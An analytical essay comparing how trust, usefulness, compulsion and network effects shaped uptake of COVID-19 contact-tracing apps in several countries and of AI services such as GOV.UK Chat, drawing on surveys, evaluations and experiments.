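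About 46% of the app's users had iPhones, and 45% of those said they used it this way, which seems high for something so inconvenient. On that basis, Garrett and colleagues estimated that 61% of users were running the app effectively before the update. If a quarter of the population had installed it, about 15% were running it effectively, and it could cover only about 2% of encounters if people mixed at random.

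On Android phones, Google required apps that used Bluetooth to ask for location access, although the government had promised that COVIDSafe would not track where people went. In a survey that Abt Associates cite, 57% of people believed that it did.

The underlying technology was also unreliable. Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues describe a ten-day test of TraceTogether in May 2020 with 18 doctors at a Singapore hospital. The app detected none of the contacts in the hospital's electronic records.

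Some of the privacy protections made COVIDSafe less useful to health staff. Contact tracers could not download the data or match it automatically with their own records, so they read names off a screen and typed them into another system. A federal employee told the evaluators that the privacy controls were necessary for public uptake but could have undermined the app.

### What contact tracers found in New South Wales

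COVIDSafe relied on health staff, rather than automatic alerts, to warn users. When someone tested positive, staff asked for permission to upload the data, checked the list of encounters and telephoned the people at risk. Researchers could therefore compare the app's results with those of ordinary contact tracing.

*Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* (Vogt, Haire and colleagues, *The Lancet Public Health*, 2022) covers every confirmed local case in people over 12 from 4 May to 4 November 2020. It draws on case records, the national COVIDSafe database, and interviews with infected people and health staff.

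| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 619 |
| Cases who used the app | 137 |
| Cases whose app data staff obtained | 92 |
| Possible contacts in that data | 205 |
| Actual close contacts, after checks by staff | 79 |
| Close contacts that ordinary tracing had missed | 17 |

Ordinary tracing found more than 25,300 close contacts in the same period, so the app added less than 0.1%. All 17 extra contacts finished quarantine without testing positive, so finding them prevented no infections. Most of the people the app flagged were not close contacts. Some were neighbours in the same block of flats or drivers waiting in separate cars at a testing clinic.

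Staff had to check each of these false leads, which sometimes delayed calls to real contacts. They told the researchers that the app added to their work and was not useful.

Only 22% of infected people used the app, which was part of the problem. If their contacts had used it at the same rate and people had mixed randomly, a perfect app would have recorded about 5% of close contacts, or roughly 1,200 people, but COVIDSafe found 79. Some of the missing contacts had shared a room with an infected person without coming within the app's range of 1.5 metres. Staff also did not obtain every user's data, often because the person had been in isolation throughout. Even so, the app probably missed most of the contacts it could have found.

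Vogt and colleagues estimated that the app detected 15% of the close contacts who could be expected to have it. This calculation already excludes contacts expected not to have the app, although the researchers thought low uptake had probably reduced the figure. Doubling uptake to 44% would have quadrupled the 79 contacts to about 316, still little more than 1% of the total. Even persuading every distrustful person to join could not have made this version of the app very useful.

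The other states had even less success. In Victoria, 15% of the 12,609 infected people whose app use was recorded said they used COVIDSafe, but the app found no new contacts. Much of the state was in lockdown, and people met few strangers. Queensland had only 60 local cases in more than six months, and fewer than five of the people infected used the app.

An app could add little in these small outbreaks, because tracers in New South Wales could interview almost everyone who tested positive and found about 41 contacts per case. The NHS app in England prevented infections with a similar share of active users, but it operated in a much larger epidemic and warned people without waiting for a human tracer.

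### What the app cost

The last upload from an infected user was in May 2021, but people kept registering. Another 16,867 joined in the app's final three months, from 16 May to 16 August 2022, when no contact tracers were using it. In total, 7.9 million people registered and 792 uploaded their data, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023).

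The app closed on 16 August 2022. It had cost more than A$21 million, including over A$10 million for development and A$7 million for advertising, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* (2022). Health minister Mark Butler said that it had identified only two infected people and 17 contacts whom manual tracers had not found. He was criticising a previous government's programme, but his figure for contacts matches the New South Wales evaluation.

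The government kept its promises about data. It deleted everything within seven weeks of the app's closure, and the privacy regulator concluded that the government had met all its legal obligations. Singapore broke a similar promise but still had far higher uptake.

### Trust predicted who used the apps

Shaun Goldfinch, Ross Taplin and Robin Gauld surveyed 500 people in Australia and 500 in New Zealand in July 2020. ANZSOG's *Trust in government increased during COVID-19 in Australia and Aotearoa-New Zealand* (2021) summarises their results.

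| | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that government was generally trustworthy | 80% | 83% |
| Were confident in public health scientists | 85% | 87% |
| Believed the app was in the public's best interests | 67% | 71% |
| Said they used a COVID-19 app | 44% | 24% |

In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more likely to use the app. Confidence in public health scientists also predicted use in Australia, but not in New Zealand. Trust and confidence predicted use better than income or education did. Most other surveys found the same pattern, which supports the official claim as it applies to differences between individuals.

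However, trust does not explain why so many people did not use the app. In Australia, 80% of respondents trusted the government and 44% used the app, so at least 36% trusted the government but did not use the app. In New Zealand, that share was at least 59%. New Zealanders were slightly more trusting than Australians but only about half as likely to use their app.

The survey also asked only whether people used an app, not whether it worked. Trust might have persuaded someone to install COVIDSafe, but the app still would not record encounters on a locked iPhone. Trust could therefore be strongly linked to reported use even if the app recorded very little.

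People who had voted for the governing party trusted the government more in both countries, and party loyalty might also have encouraged them to use an app that their party's leaders promoted. Another possible confounder is a general readiness to follow health advice. Goldfinch and Taplin (2022), in *A cross-sectional international study shows confidence in public health scientists predicts use*, examined this among about 1,000 people in each of the United States, Japan and Hong Kong. People who trusted the government more were more likely to use an app, though the link was not statistically significant in Japan. They did not wear masks or practise social distancing more than others, and in Japan and Hong Kong they did both less.

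These results suggest that trust matters particularly when people have to give the government their data. If trusting people were simply more cautious, they should have worn masks more often too. But the study relied on a single questionnaire, and only 20–24% of people in each place said they used an app.

### Compulsory check-ins at Australian venues

Contact tracers told Abt Associates in interviews that they most needed help with restaurants, bars, nightclubs and festivals. In a badly ventilated room, people can catch the virus from someone much more than 1.5 metres away, so COVIDSafe would miss many of those at risk. A record of who was in the building is more useful, and state governments collected these records by making QR code check-ins compulsory at many venues.

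Australians used the same phones for both systems and trusted the authorities behind them about equally. Confidence in the state and federal responses differed by only 4 points in the Lowy poll. The state systems differed from COVIDSafe in that scanning a code was compulsory, took a few seconds and did not depend on Bluetooth. Because each state ran its own system, there was no national total to compare with COVIDSafe's registrations, and a count of compulsory scans would mainly show how often people went out.

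Before COVIDSafe's launch, Dennis and colleagues asked Australians about a system that would track every mobile phone, with no way to opt out, and help the police fine or arrest people who broke lockdown. In response, 79% accepted it, more than the 70% who said they would download a voluntary app. People also thought it would be the most effective of the systems in the surveys. These answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that many Australians cared more about whether a system would work than about having a choice.

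### New Zealand, where scanning followed the outbreaks

New Zealand is a better test of voluntary check-ins because its health ministry published the number of scans. *User Experiences of the NZ COVID Tracer App in New Zealand* (Tretiakov and Hunter, 2021) describes how use changed during 2020. NZ COVID Tracer launched on 20 May as a private diary of the places a person had visited. From 15 June it could also warn users who had been somewhere at about the same time as an infected person.

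Few people used it in June and July, when the country had almost no restrictions. On 12 August officials discovered a case in Auckland with no known source, and the city went back into lockdown. The daily number of scans rose about a hundredfold. It fell considerably once restrictions ended, but stayed well above its earlier level. Scanning did not pick up again when cases rose among arriving travellers in October and November.

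Higher trust cannot explain the hundredfold increase in scanning, because 83% of New Zealanders already considered the government trustworthy in July, when hardly anyone was scanning. The outbreak is a more likely cause. The government also made QR posters compulsory at most businesses from 19 August, which gave people more places to scan. But they cannot explain the whole pattern, because the posters stayed up when scanning fell.

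By 13 November, 2.3 million people had registered, almost half the population, but fewer than one in six of them used the app daily, or less than 8% of the population. Some users had trouble logging in because the app required a strong password every 30 days and locked out people who had forgotten it. As in Australia, a measure meant to protect people's data made the app harder to use.

Tretiakov and Hunter interviewed 34 users in Auckland in late October and early November. Privacy had little influence on whether they used the app, and they talked more about protecting the community than about their own health. Many had scanned less as the alert level fell. The researchers recruited only users, through Facebook, so the interviews cannot show why other people did not use the app.

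On 7 November an infected person visited businesses in Auckland, and contact tracers could reach very few of the other visitors through the app. In response, the health ministry urged people to scan more often.

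## AI services, where use and trust come apart

AI has spread quickly since governments closed their contact-tracing apps. As with the apps, people who trust AI more are more likely to use it. But researchers who tracked both use at work and willingness to rely on AI in 17 countries found that, between 2022 and 2024, use rose in all 17 while willingness fell in 12.

### Denmark and Romania

In October 2026, Lucau and colleagues compared the two EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request). No single survey covered use, trust and skills in both countries, so they combined several.

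| Measure | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months, ages 16–74 (2025) | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| Willing to trust AI (winter 2024–25) | 41% | 45% |
| Tend to trust the national government (spring 2026) | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust the legal system (spring 2026) | 90% | 45% |
| Consider their digital skills sufficient for daily life (2024) | 89% | 56% |

Danes were 2.7 times as likely as Romanians to use generative AI and far more likely to trust their government, but trust in AI differed by only four points between the two countries, which could be due to sampling error.

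Lucau and colleagues think that digital skills and opportunities at work and in education explain the difference in use better than trust does. Danes were about 2.3 times as likely as Romanians to use generative AI for private purposes, but more than five times as likely to use it for work or formal education. Among people aged 25–54 with higher education, 67% of Danes and 45% of Romanians had used it. Among those aged 55–74 with a medium level of education, the figures were 18% and 3%.

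Skills are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. The skills figures come from one question in which people rated their own skills. In another survey, Danes and Romanians reported the same level of knowledge of AI, but Romanians were more confident that they could use it.

The trust figures also cover a different group of people from the use figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, measured use in the whole population aged 16–74. The trust figures come from online panels, and 56% of the Romanian panel had a degree. Romanian panel members used AI slightly more than Danish ones. The Romanian panel probably included too few of the less educated people who hardly ever use generative AI. If they distrust it, the true Romanian trust figure is below 45%. In a separate EU survey, 86% of Danes but only 55% of Romanians had a positive view of robots and AI at work.

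Trends within Denmark avoid the problem of comparing two countries. The share of Danes using generative AI privately nearly doubled, from 33% in October 2023 to 62% in December 2025, according to a Danish research centre that Lucau and colleagues cite. Yet the centre's index of trust in AI remained low, at 0.41.

### Use and trust across 47 countries

The trust figures for Denmark and Romania come from the largest study of the subject, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They measured trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. They counted people as regular users if they used AI at least every few months, which is a low threshold.

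Overall, 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. The table shows 10 of the 47 countries.

| Country | Use AI regularly | Willing to trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 92% | 79% |
| India | 92% | 76% |
| China | 89% | 68% |
| Singapore | 73% | 50% |
| Lithuania | 69% | 34% |
| United States | 53% | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 42% |
| Hungary | 50% | 54% |
| Japan | 50% | 28% |
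| Netherlands | 43% | 33% |

The correlation between AI use and trust in AI is 0.86 across all 47 countries and about 0.7 among the 30 advanced economies, calculated from the published percentages. Both are stronger than the 0.62 correlation between trust in government and app uptake in eight European countries, partly because the Melbourne researchers asked about trust in AI itself, which is more closely related to the decision to use it.

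Part of the correlation probably reflects who answered the survey. Panels in emerging economies over-represented young, urban and university-educated people, who use and trust AI more everywhere. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after they adjusted for age and education, but they did not adjust for income or whether people lived in cities. High earners were about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI, and more than 80% of them used it regularly, compared with fewer than half of low earners.

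For individuals, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so trust accounts for about 23% of the variation in how often people use AI. Expecting or experiencing benefits from AI correlated with use nearly as strongly, at about 0.4.

Employees who never used AI at work seldom cited distrust as the reason. Most (58%) said AI was not helpful or necessary for their job, 14% said they did not know how to use it, and only 12% said they did not trust it. In several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15–20% cited distrust. Non-users of the SwissCovid app gave similar answers, although distrust may have led some people in both groups to think the technology was useless.

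### What a model of one survey can show

Gillespie and colleagues also modelled why people trust AI. They used structural equation modelling, in which researchers first decide which attitudes influence which, then estimate several relationships at once. In their model, four factors influence trust, which in turn influences acceptance, meaning how far people approve of the use of AI. The numbers are standardised effects, as in the study of TraceTogether users.

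| Influence | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI governance | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge and training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Confidence in AI governance combines the beliefs that current laws make AI safe and that governments, companies and other bodies will use it in the public interest. It is by far the strongest predictor of trust, with an effect of 0.62, which seems to support governments that want to build trust through regulation. But expected benefits matter more for acceptance than for trust. Trust has an effect of 0.43 on acceptance, and confidence in governance has a direct effect of 0.17, so the total effect of governance on acceptance is about 0.44 (0.62 × 0.43 + 0.17), compared with about 0.32 for benefits.

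The model covers acceptance of AI but not use. Someone can approve of AI in hospitals without opening a chatbot, or use a chatbot every day while disapproving of its effect on society. Even a perfect model of acceptance would therefore not show whether trust leads to uptake, which is the last step in the official argument.

Adding a measure of use would not settle the question either. People answered everything in one sitting, so the direction of cause would be as unclear as in the app surveys. A model with cause and effect reversed can often fit the same answers equally well. Gillespie and colleagues write that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from their data.

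Governance and trust are also hard to separate in a questionnaire, because saying that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest is close to saying that you trust AI. This overlap may explain why the four influences together account for 79% of the variation in trust, an unusually high share for a survey of attitudes. In the same study, 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if organisations monitored its accuracy or allowed human intervention, but experiments that give such assurances to only some participants are a better test of whether the assurances increase trust.

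*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) has the same limitation. Lai, Ran and colleagues surveyed 934 adults in December 2025 and found that those who trusted generative AI more used it more often and for more purposes. The researchers note that people may also use a technology because it is convenient, because their employer requires it or because they have no alternative.

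### Rising use and falling trust

The Melbourne team had asked many of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between then and the winter of 2024–25, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%. Over the same period, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%.

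Across the 17 countries, the correlation between the change in employees' use of AI and the change in willingness to rely on it, calculated from the published figures, is almost exactly zero. If trust were the main driver of use, one would expect use to have grown least where trust fell most. In the United States, use at work rose from 37% to 66% while average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.9 out of 7. In Japan, willingness fell from 4.0 to 3.3, the largest drop, but use barely changed, rising from 49% to 51%.

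With only 17 countries and scores rounded to one decimal place, this calculation cannot rule out a moderate relationship. Each survey also had different respondents, and some employees may have used AI because their employers expected it. Use might have grown even faster if trust had not fallen, but trust was clearly not a precondition for the growth.

ChatGPT made AI much more useful and much easier to get at about the time the first survey ended, which better explains the growth. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that wider use then reduced trust, because people saw the mistakes AI makes. If so, use affected trust, but in the opposite direction from the one usually proposed for the apps.

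Surveys from 2026 mostly show the same combination of wide use and wary users:

- About 40% of Europeans use generative AI at least weekly, and 69% of users say they use it more than a year ago. Among barriers to further use, 39% name privacy or data protection, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*.
- In the United States, 52% of people are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, according to a Pew Research Center study reported by Lahiri (2026).
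- Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, particularly among young adults, Gallup found in a survey with Bentley University.
- ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in June, as TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported, citing the data company Sensor Tower.

American confidence that AI will act in the public interest was 46% in both late 2024 and August 2026, but the parties switched places. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. These large changes offer a good test of the official claim that trust drives use. If it does, Republicans' use should have grown faster than Democrats' over the same period. The survey also found that 48% of daily users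 were worried about AI.

People can use AI without trusting it much because many uses carry little risk. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email, for example, can read the draft before sending it. The Next Web (2026) reported Pew figures from February that fit this explanation. Only 13% of Americans used chatbots for news, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. People may need much more trust to depend on AI than to try it.

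### Three kinds of AI in public services

Most of these surveys are about AI in general or commercial tools such as ChatGPT. In public services, the link between trust and uptake depends on who decides whether to use the system. A government can offer AI as an option, make it the default or apply it without giving people a choice.

| Kind of system | Examples | Who decides | What uptake counts | How distrust shows |
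|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen service | Government chatbot | Each member of the public | People who start using it | People ignore it or stop using it |
| Default service | AI phone line, automated border gate | The agency, though people may be able to opt out | People who do not ask for an alternative | People ask for a member of staff |
| Imposed system | Fraud scoring, police face recognition | The agency | Agencies, staff or cases | Complaints, court cases and votes |

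#### A chatbot that people can ignore

GOV.UK Chat answers questions in plain English using the UK Government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, made it available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. By mid-May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, so only about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot.

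That is about 300 questions a day. By comparison, Government Technology's *GOV.UK Chat now available on GOV.UK app* reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that research suggests the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. In July, GDS (2026) wrote that "thousands" of people were using the chatbot, and in August GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental.

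The 1.4% is not evidence of distrust, because it covers a period when GDS deliberately did not advertise the chatbot and people had to install the app, sign in and opt in before using it. Four readers who commented on the launch announcement asked about the GOV.UK website, where the chatbot was not available, and another asked about people without smartphones. The public was not avoiding AI in general. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that 54% of adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier.

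Pilots of GOV.UK Chat gave some evidence about how useful the chatbot was. It answered 88% of questions within its scope and took an average of 10.7 seconds, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers, an improvement unrelated to trust in the government.

#### Services that people get unless they object

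At an automated border gate, software compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Travellers who dislike this can usually queue for an officer instead, and callers to an AI phone line may be able to ask for a person. In both cases, uptake means the share of people who do not opt out, including those who are in a hurry, have not noticed the AI or cannot find the alternative.

An agency can raise this kind of uptake by closing staffed desks or making callers wait longer for a person. Neither change makes the system more trustworthy or more trusted. A more useful measure of distrust is how many people choose staff over the system when both take the same time.

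Commercial products show how much a default can increase use. In the Ofcom research, 75% of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes, while 54% of all adults said they used AI tools. Although the two groups differ slightly, many people evidently read AI output without considering themselves users of AI. Similarly, 90% of people in the Melbourne study used social media, but 47% of respondents did not know that it relied on AI, so distrust of AI could not have kept them from using it.

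#### Systems that agencies apply to the public

A benefits agency may use software to score claims for fraud risk, and police may use cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The agency, rather than the claimant or passer-by, adopts the system, so uptake means the number of agencies using it or the share of claims or faces it processes.

AI-assisted chest X-rays are also in this group, even though their purpose is to help patients, because hospitals decide whether to use the software.

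People are most wary of some of the AI uses over which they have least choice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more support for AI that helps people do their work, as in medical diagnosis, than for AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. In a Danish survey cited by Lucau and colleagues, 40% of people were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% in law and public case handling.

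Distrust of these systems can still affect whether agencies keep them, because voters, courts and the press can put pressure on officials. This effect comes through politics rather than individual decisions to use a service, so the number of cases processed could keep rising until a court or minister stops the system.

### Public servants as users

Staff may not use AI even after their agency has adopted it. Futurescot, a Scottish technology publication, surveyed 130 people across Scotland's public sector, with some from charities, and published the results in November 2026. The survey is so small that even a random sample would have a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points either way, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer its 63 questions.

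*Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that about three-quarters of respondents used their organisation's approved AI tools, and 52% did so at least weekly. Their average trust in AI was only 4.5 out of 10, and 89% worried about its tendency to make things up. One NHS digital specialist said "I do not 'trust' the models" but added that they could still be useful.

Twenty people had approved tools but chose not to use them, and their trust was very low, averaging 1.7 compared with about 5.0 for everyone else. Sixteen of the 20 thought that AI was largely hype or that its risks outweighed its benefits, so doubts about its usefulness may explain their refusal just as well as distrust does. The 20 were about one in six of the staff with access. Raising their trust might lead a few more people to use the tools, but most staff already used them with only middling trust.

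Defaults and employers' rules strongly affected which tools people used. Of the 98 people who used approved tools, 94 used Microsoft Copilot, which comes with software that many public bodies already have. Some staff said their employers blocked the alternatives. Even so, 21% of respondents admitted using unapproved personal tools for work at least occasionally.

Trust seemed to matter more for what staff let AI do than for whether they used it. They were willing to let it draft a letter but much less willing to give it power over decisions about someone's benefits or care. Counting users misses this difference because someone who uses AI to tidy meeting notes counts the same as someone who accepts its advice on a claim.

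Staff may also rely on AI more than their stated trust suggests. In the Melbourne study, about two in three employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes because of AI. These figures cover all kinds of employer, but they suggest a risk for public bodies that measure success by how many staff use AI, because staff can use a system more than its quality justifies.

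### Which lessons from the apps carry over

The main difference between a chatbot and a contact-tracing app is that only the app needs many users to be useful. If 1.4% of people ran a Bluetooth app, it would cover about 0.02% of encounters under random mixing, so almost nobody would benefit. GOV.UK Chat can answer a question about childcare equally well however many people use it. Expecting few others to use it is therefore no reason to avoid it, and it cannot get stuck at low uptake in the way StopCovid did. Friends' recommendations may still help people discover it.

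Chatbot users also benefit directly, whereas the apps mostly protected other people. Someone who asks a chatbot about the State Pension gets an answer in seconds and can judge whether it seems helpful. Civic duty, which many people gave as their reason for installing the NHS contact-tracing app, is therefore unlikely to matter much for a chatbot, and usefulness probably matters more.

Trying a chatbot also requires less trust than using a contact-tracing app. GOV.UK Chat links to official guidance so that people can check its answers, whereas app users could not check whether an alert was right. GDS tells people not to enter personal information and filters it out if they do. That should reduce the worries about surveillance that put people off the apps, at least while the chatbot gives only general information. People would need to trust such a tool much more if a government linked it to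 their tax or benefit records or let it act for them.

Several lessons from the apps do carry over. One is that the body running a system can have a different reputation from ministers. In advanced economies, 78% of people in the Melbourne study had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare bodies to use AI in the public interest, compared with 58% for their government. A chatbot may also involve several organisations, as the apps did with Google and Apple. GDS (2026) reported in March that GOV.UK Chat runs on Amazon's Bedrock platform with Anthropic's Claude models. Its users therefore rely on both companies as well as on the government.

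Practical barriers apply to AI services too. A person needs a suitable phone, an account and some confidence with technology to use GOV.UK Chat, just as COVIDSafe users needed a phone that could run it properly. A government can also raise uptake without raising trust by removing the alternatives. Singapore did this when it made its app or token a condition of entry, and a government with a chatbot could do it by closing the phone line.

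## The cases compared by trust, usefulness, compulsion and other people's use

Governments rarely changed one thing at a time, so some cases are better evidence than others about what causes uptake. The last column of the table is a judgement of how strong each case is as evidence, based mainly on how easily something else could have produced the same result.

| Case | What changed | What stayed roughly the same | What uptake did | Strength of the inference |
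|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, September 2020 to April 2021 | The government announced an entry rule, gave out tokens, then broke a promise about data | The tracing technology and its operator | Rose from about 40% of the population to about 92% of people over six | Moderate that the rule, tokens and reopening together outweighed the broken promise; weak for any one of them |
| France, October 2020 to January 2022 | New functions, then the health pass | Operator, central server and trust in the government | Registrations rose from 4% to 59% of the population | Strong that uptake can rise without more trust; moderate that the pass was the main cause |
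| Germany, payments | Random offers of up to 5 euros | Everything else, on average | Rose by 17 points | Strong for a short-term effect on panel members |
| Germany, videos | Random two-minute videos | Everything else, on average | No measurable change | Strong that short messages do little; weak on trust itself |
| England and Wales, December 2020 to July 2021 | Venues reopened and asked for contact details; the Delta variant spread | The NHS name and the on-phone design | Active users rose from 29% to 38% of people over 16 | Weak to moderate for the venue rule |
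| Australia, April to October 2020 | Developers fixed an iPhone fault | The privacy law and voluntary use | Registrations reached 28% of the population | Strong that high trust does not guarantee high uptake; weak on what held it down |
| New Zealand, August 2020 | An outbreak in Auckland; compulsory QR posters | The app | Daily scans rose about a hundredfold | Moderate for the outbreak |
| AI at work in 17 countries, 2022 to 2024–25 | AI tools improved; willingness to rely on them fell | Very little | Use rose from 54% to 67% of employees | Moderate that use can grow while trust falls; weak on the effect of trust |

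### Trust never changed on its own

Singapore came closest to a test of trust, but an entry rule was coming, so its figures cannot show how distrust would have affected a purely voluntary app. The surveys of AI at work have a similar weakness, because the tools became far more useful in the same two years that trust fell. Trust hardly changed in France, so its figures cannot show the effect of a large change in trust.

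The largest difference in uptake by trust was in Germany, where uptake was 27 to 44 points higher among people who trusted the government than among those who did not. Payment had a smaller effect, at 17 points, but the evidence that it caused uptake is much stronger because Munzert and colleagues chose at random who was offered money.

The two figures also measure different things. If half of the German gap is causal, a government could raise uptake among distrustful people by 14 to 22 points, but only by making them as trusting as everyone else. An offer of a few euros raised uptake by about as much across the whole panel within weeks.

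### Usefulness, as people saw it

The French health pass is the clearest case of a new use raising uptake, but it doesn't separate usefulness from compulsion, because the app was useful only to people who had to show a certificate. New Zealand's case separates the two better, because nobody had to scan the posters when the outbreak made a record of visits more valuable.

Doubts about usefulness also appear in surveys of people who did not download the apps. *Public Perspectives on Exposure Notification Apps* reports that 43% of 959 respondents in Québec had downloaded Canada's app by mid-2021. The main reasons for not downloading it were having few social contacts and doubting that it worked. But government messages were the largest influence on people who did download it.

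People who think an app is useful are not always willing to use it. For *52 Weeks Later* (2023), researchers showed people in the United States and Germany descriptions of imaginary COVID-19 apps in three survey rounds between June 2020 and May 2021. The apps had five purposes, from contact tracing to enforcing quarantine. For each purpose, people rated the apps' usefulness slightly higher than their own willingness to use them. Willingness also fell gradually over the year for most purposes.

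People's beliefs about how well an app worked also affected uptake more directly than its actual performance did. Some people in England stopped using an app that was preventing infections, while Australians kept registering for one that contact tracers no longer used.

### Compulsion

Compulsion coincided with very high uptake in Singapore, Qatar and China but not in India. These four countries are so different that comparing them gives little indication of how much compulsion affects uptake.

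Barak, Gallo and Langtry (2022), in *The economic and health impacts of contact tracing and quarantine programs*, compared rules in an interactive online experiment with 731 Americans. A fully mandatory programme of tracing and quarantine did better than an optional one, which did better than no programme. Rules are easier to enforce in an online experiment than in a city where people leave their tokens at home, so the advantage of a real mandate is probably smaller.

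What a rule requires matters too, since the French health pass brought in many users who never took part in tracing.

### Other people's use

Other people's use is the least tested of the four factors. No government or researcher varied it while holding the others constant, which would be hard to do because other people's use is itself uptake. Anything that brought in new users in Singapore or France also gave the remaining non-users more reason to join. The English and German surveys found only a correlation between friends' views and app use.

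The closest thing to an experiment took place in Pennsylvania. In *Effect of Nudges on Downloads of COVID-19 Exposure Notification Apps*, Sharif, Dixon and colleagues (2021) sent one of four emails to each of 39,937 members of a health insurer. Each email described the benefit of the state's app either to the reader or to friends, family and the community, and two of the four also mentioned that over 650,000 Pennsylvanians had already downloaded it. The table gives the share of people who clicked on the download link, among those who opened the email.

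| Benefit described | No mention of other users | 650,000 other users mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| To other people | 17.7% | 8.4% |
| To the reader | 9.0% | 8.3% |

Mentioning other users halved the clicks when the email appealed to public spirit, and made little difference otherwise. The drop is the opposite of what the network effect predicts. Sharif and colleagues suggest that people who heard that many others had joined felt less needed. Or 650,000 users, about 5% of the state's population, may have sounded too few to make the app work. The researchers counted clicks rather than downloads, and changed only what people read about strangers, not how many of their friends had the app.

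Without this evidence, the other experiments could understate or overstate how much a payment would raise uptake across a whole population. Suppose every 10 extra points of uptake persuade another 3% of the population to join. Those people persuade others in turn, so a payment that directly adds 17 points would eventually add about 24 (17 ÷ 0.7). If people instead respond as they did in Pennsylvania, and every 10 extra points put off 3%, the same payment would add only about 13 (17 ÷ 1.3). An experiment on scattered individuals misses both effects. Researchers could have measured them by paying people in randomly chosen towns and counting downloads among their unpaid neighbours.

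### How trust and usefulness overlap

Researchers who study why people adopt technology usually start from a standard model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), first developed for software in offices. Its main parts are:

- performance expectancy, the belief that the technology brings benefits, which is close to perceived efficacy;
- effort expectancy, meaning how easy it seems to use;
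- social influence, the belief that people who matter to the user think they should use it;
- facilitating conditions, such as having the right equipment and support.

The first three influence people's intention to use the technology. Intention and facilitating conditions then influence use. The model also includes voluntariness, because whether people have a choice may affect the strength of some of these links. Trust is not in the original model.

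Hooda, Gupta and colleagues pooled the results of 90 studies of online government services in a meta-analysis, *The effects of Trust on Behavioral Intention and Use Behavior within e-government*. The correlations below are higher than those in the original studies because the team corrected them for measurement error.

| Factor | Correlation with intention | Results pooled | Correlation with use | Results pooled |
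|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the service | 0.57 | 33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Performance expectancy | 0.59 | 68 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.58 | 43 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Social influence | 0.48 | 50 | 0.48 | 3 |

Trust and usefulness are about equally related to intention. Trust has the strongest link with use, but that finding is based on four results covering 1,774 people. Trust's correlation with intention averages 0.57, but Hooda and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between 0.24 and 0.89 in 90% of settings, so the average is a poor guide to any particular service. *A meta-analysis of the impact of trust on technology acceptance model* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2011) also found that the effect of trust depends on the context.

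Trust and usefulness had a correlation of 0.53, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Among people who find a service equally useful, the standardised effect of trust on intention falls from 0.57 to about 0.36, calculated only from the correlations between trust, usefulness and intention. The 0.57 estimate is right if trust makes a service seem useful, and 0.36 is closer if people trust a service because it is useful.

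Hooda and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their first model, in which trust affected only intention, fitted the data poorly, so they improved the fit by adding four links, including one from usefulness to trust. But a good fit does not show which factor influences the other, and they had excluded experiments. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies of AI in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* and likewise concluded that usefulness works through trust and attitudes. The Singapore survey by Kang and colleagues supports the opposite order, because people who trusted the government more also believed more strongly in the app's benefits six months later. Both could be true if trust shapes people's first impressions and experience then changes their trust.

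Trust may also spread through other people. Alsyouf, Lutfi and colleagues (*Exposure Detection Applications Acceptance*, 2022) surveyed 586 people in Saudi Arabia and found that trust in the government was linked to accepting an app partly through social influence. For example, a person who trusts the ministry may recommend its app to a brother who has no opinion of the ministry. A single survey cannot confirm this, but if it is right, comparing trusting and distrustful individuals would understate the effect of trust.

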